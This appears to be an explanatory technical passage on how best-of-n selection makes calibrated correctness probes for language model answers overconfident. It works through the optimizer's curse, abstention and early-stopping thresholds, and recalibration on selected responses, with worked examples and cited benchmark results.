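Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty

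The Brier score combines reliability, which is the calibration error; resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between score bins; and uncertainty, which depends only on overall accuracy. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.081 for the probe and 0.184 for stated confidence. About half of the probe's advantage came from resolution. If the Multi-Sequence Verifier (MSV), which scores all the candidates together, selects better than a probe, it must rank responses to the same question better, because changing the scale of the scores cannot by itself improve selection.

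### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, as in the winner's curse.

In the simplest case, n options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is then too high by this many standard deviations on average:

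| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

The excess grows slowly but without limit. It is smaller when the options really differ, because a clearly better option is often selected for its actual quality. Smith and Winkler published a correction to some of their simulated figures in 2007, but it did not change this pattern.

Calibration doesn't protect a probe from the curse in probe selection, because the n responses all answer the same question. A calibrated score of 0.7 already allows for luck, since 70% of all responses with that score are correct. If the n responses answered n unrelated questions, 70% of the winners with a score of 0.7 would also be correct.

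### A calibrated probe that becomes overconfident

Suppose a model answers half the questions in a benchmark correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe scores each response either 0.7 or 0.3. It gives 0.7 to 75% of responses to the easy questions and 25% of responses to the hard ones, whether or not the response is correct.

On single responses, this probe is perfectly calibrated. Three quarters of the responses scored 0.7 come from easy questions, so their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the others. After selection, the results are:

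| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of winners scored 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Accuracy of winners scored 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of winners scored 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | – |
| Average winning score | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of all winners | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

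A hard question has a 25% chance of producing a score of 0.7 with one response, and a 68% chance of producing at least one with four. Hard questions' share of the selected answers scored 0.7 therefore rises from 25% at n = 1 to 41% at n = 4, and the accuracy of those answers falls. Overall accuracy does not change, because scores are unrelated to correctness within a question.

When scores are continuous, selecting the highest-scoring of n responses multiplies each question's weight among winners with score s by F(s)^(n−1), where F(s) is the chance that another response to that question scores below s. On hard questions most scores are low, so F(s) is close to 1 when s is high. As n grows, winners with a given score therefore come increasingly from hard questions, where a response with that score is usually less likely to be correct.

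### When the effect vanishes

In the example, the other scores contain information that the winning score ignores. With four responses, the chance that a winner scored 0.7 is correct depends on how many of the four received that score:

| Responses scored 0.7, out of four | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is correct | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

When one response to a question scores high and three others score low, the question is probably hard and the high score was probably luck. A probe that reads one response at a time scores each response without using the other scores, so it can't correct for this.

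The overconfidence disappears if each response's score is its probability of being correct given all n responses. Those responses determine the winner, so the winner is correct with probability equal to its score. This remains true when averaged over all possible sets of responses, so the winning score is calibrated for every n.

The effect also disappears if the other responses provide no information about whether a response is correct beyond what its own score provides. For example, a calibrated probe that reads only the question gives all n responses the same score. Its scores remain calibrated for the responses it selects, although it selects no better than chance.

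Scoring each response separately also leaves out information about which answers are incompatible. In the Seville example, the probe gives one "Guadiana" response a score of 0.78 and one "Guadalquivir" response 0.72. At most one of the rivers can be right, so the two scores, which sum to 1.50, cannot both be probabilities given all the responses. Xi and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Qwen's stated confidences, which summed to 2.29 on average for mutually exclusive answers. After they trained a version of Qwen to state the probe's scores, the average sum was 1.38, still above the limit of 1.

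In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) studied a model that drafted several questions it could ask a helper model while working on a mathematics problem. A probe used each draft to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Final accuracy was lower when the gap between the highest and lowest predictions was larger.

### Calibration before selection

On single responses, the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA was much better calibrated than the model's own stated confidence. The ECEs for Qwen were:

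| Dataset | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.075 | 0.661 |

The results outside TriviaQA depend partly on the choice of layer and settings. Among 40 configurations that were almost equally good on TriviaQA validation data, the worst had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions and 0.164 on NQ-open.

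A low ECE on single responses is weak evidence that the probe is calibrated on the responses it selects. Choosing among 32 responses raised Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA by 4.9 percentage points. For the selected responses' scores to match their accuracy on average, they could exceed the average score by only about the same amount. If the scores for each question were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of the 32 would exceed the average by about 10 points, twice the gain in accuracy. On SimpleQA-Verified, selection raised accuracy by less than one point, so almost any increase in the score would be overconfidence.

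The probe's scale transferred poorly to mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, it still ranked responses well, with a pooled AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. Of the Qwen responses tested, 94.4% were correct, so nearly all of this error must be underconfidence. The average score was between about 0.55 and 0.66. Selection would raise those scores and might even reduce the calibration error, but only because its upward bias would offset the probe's underconfidence.

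### Calibration after selection

Kim and colleagues measured calibration on the selected answers themselves. The ECEs on Omni-MATH were:

| Scorer | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.121 | 0.230 | 0.330 | 0.419 |
| MSV, all n responses | – | 0.170 | 0.178 | 0.130 |

The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) on the selected answers more than triples between n = 1 and n = 64. If the probe's scores are too high in every bin, their average equals the accuracy plus the ECE. On that assumption, the average score of the selected answers rises from about 36% to about 75%, while their accuracy rises only from 24% to 33%.

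Selection harms MSV's calibration much less than the probe's. MSV's ECE was about 0.127 before selection with either four or 16 responses, and selection added four to five points. It added 11 points to the probe's ECE at n = 4 and 21 at n = 16. This fits the theory, since cross-entropy training pushes MSV's scores towards the probability of being correct given all n responses. The scores only approximate that probability, especially on problems harder than the training ones, so some error remains.

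Scoring responses together seems to matter more than the type of network. The version of MSV that sees one response at a time also became very overconfident. These are its ECEs at n = 64, with and without weighted voting:

| Benchmark | Highest score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.213 | 0.130 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.356 | 0.177 |
| AMC12 | 0.352 | 0.193 |
| AIME | 0.316 | 0.130 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.450 | 0.292 |

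For weighted voting, Kim and colleagues divide each answer's total score by the total for all answers, so the probabilities of competing answers sum to 1. At n = 64, this reduces the ECE by 35% to 59%. It works badly with few responses, because if all four of four responses agree, their answer gets a probability of 1 even if all their scores are low. Across all Omni-MATH answers, before selection, probe-weighted voting with four responses had an ECE of 0.33, compared with 0.12 for the probe alone.

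Kim and colleagues also drew reliability diagrams for the selected AIME answers. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each score bin against the average score in that bin, so a perfectly calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal. MSV's curve was closer to the diagonal than those of the scorers that judge one response at a time.

The Brier scores show how misleading a winning score can be. On the selected Omni-MATH answers at n = 64, the one-response version of MSV had a Brier score of about 0.41. Giving every answer the same probability of 32%, the scorer's actual accuracy, would have produced 0.22. (The 0.41 is half the printed value, which appears to count the error once for the correct outcome and once for the incorrect one.)

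Some of the measured ECE is sampling noise, because each benchmark has at most 448 problems. In the TriviaQA data of Xi and colleagues, the probe's ECE was 0.015 over 10,000 responses but ranged from 0.028 to 0.053 in random samples of 500. Noise could account for a few hundredths of MSV's remaining ECE, but it cannot explain the probe's ECE of 0.419.

### Deciding when to abstain

Many systems decline to answer when the winning score is below a threshold. A threshold chosen on single responses becomes too lenient as n grows. In the example with two kinds of question, a system with a threshold of 0.7 answers half the questions with 70% accuracy at n = 1, but 95% of them with 52% accuracy at n = 8.

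Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two, and declining to answer scores zero. Answering is then worthwhile if the chance of being correct is above two thirds. Answers with confidence above this threshold earn 0.10 points on average at n = 1 but lose 0.44 at n = 8, although the probe's confidence is still 0.7.

The system could also choose the response with the highest score but use all n scores to decide whether to return it. In the example, counting how many of eight responses scored 0.7 identifies the kind of question correctly about 93% of the time. The highest score alone hardly helps, because it is 0.7 for nearly every question.

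### Stopping at the first high score

Some systems generate responses one at a time and stop when a score passes a threshold. This saves computation but has the same problem. If the system in the example stops at the first score of 0.7, the accuracy of the returned answer depends on when it stopped:

| Stopped at response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

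The score is the same each time, but earlier low scores suggest the question is hard. Rao and colleagues found the same pattern when experts rechecked mathematics solutions.

The early-stopping method of Kim and colleagues compares many more scores. It generates 64 responses in parallel, asks for a provisional answer whenever the model writes "Wait", and stops all 64 as soon as one provisional answer scores above a threshold. On AIME, the word appears about once every 200 tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, each response can produce about 20 provisional answers, so the 64 responses together can produce roughly 1,300. Because scores from the same response are closely related, a lucky high score is less likely than it would be among 1,300 independent scores, but still much more likely than with a single score.

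Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by cross-validation to balance accuracy and speed as desired. A threshold chosen this way doesn't have to be a true probability, because applying the same increasing function to every score would change the threshold but not the accuracies and speeds the system can achieve. But a given score should indicate the same chance of being correct for different questions and at different stages of the reasoning. MSV appears to be more consistent in this way. On MATH, it matched the highest accuracy of the one-response scorers with less than half as many tokens.

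### Recalibrating on selected responses

A simple remedy is to calibrate the probe on its own winners, using the same n as the deployed system:

1. Sample n responses to each of a set of labelled questions that played no part in training the probe.
2. Select the highest-scoring response to each question and record its score and whether it is correct.
3. Fit an increasing function from the winning score to the probability of being correct.
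4. Apply this function to winning scores in deployment.

In the example, this lowers a winning score of 0.7 to 0.57 at n = 4 and to 0.52 at n = 8. The selected answers stay the same. A function fitted at one n is wrong at another, so a system that varies n needs a separate function for each n or one that takes n as an input.

If each question has a pool of more than n responses, the fit can use all of them, weighting each by the probability that the probe would select it from n responses drawn at random from the pool, as given by the subset formula. This reduces the noise from which responses happen to be drawn, but the number of questions still limits the fit's precision.

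Recalibration makes the stated probability match the accuracy of the selected answers, but it may not separate easy questions from hard ones. At n = 8 in the example, 95% of questions get the same probability of 0.52. The average of the n scores can separate them better, and selection does not inflate it, but it stays too close to 0.5. In the example, it approaches 0.6 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, where the true accuracies are 0.9 and 0.1. Xi and colleagues observed similar compression with a real probe. Only 41.6% of the training questions had an average probe score of at least 0.95, although Qwen answered 57.5% of them correctly at least 95% of the time.

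A better fit would use both the average logit for the question and how far the winner's logit exceeds it. The fitted weight on the excess shows how much of that excess to trust. If the average logit is 0, the winner's is 2 and the weight is a quarter, the adjusted logit is 0.5, and the stated probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62. Smith and Winkler recommend a similar correction for the optimizer's curse, using Bayesian methods to pull uncertain estimates towards what was expected beforehand.

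A correction fitted on one dataset may not transfer to another. When Xi and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Qwen's stated confidence on TriviaQA, it almost eliminated the calibration error there. On the other three datasets, the average ECE fell only from 0.542 to 0.274.

Consistent mistakes are harder to correct. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues shuffled the answer options and found questions on which Qwen kept choosing the same wrong answer. The probe's average score on these questions was 0.67, although only 4% of the responses were correct. Because most of the responses score high, comparing their scores does not reveal the mistake. Recalibration can lower every score of 0.67 to the average accuracy of responses with that score, but it cannot separate these mistakes from correct answers with the same score.
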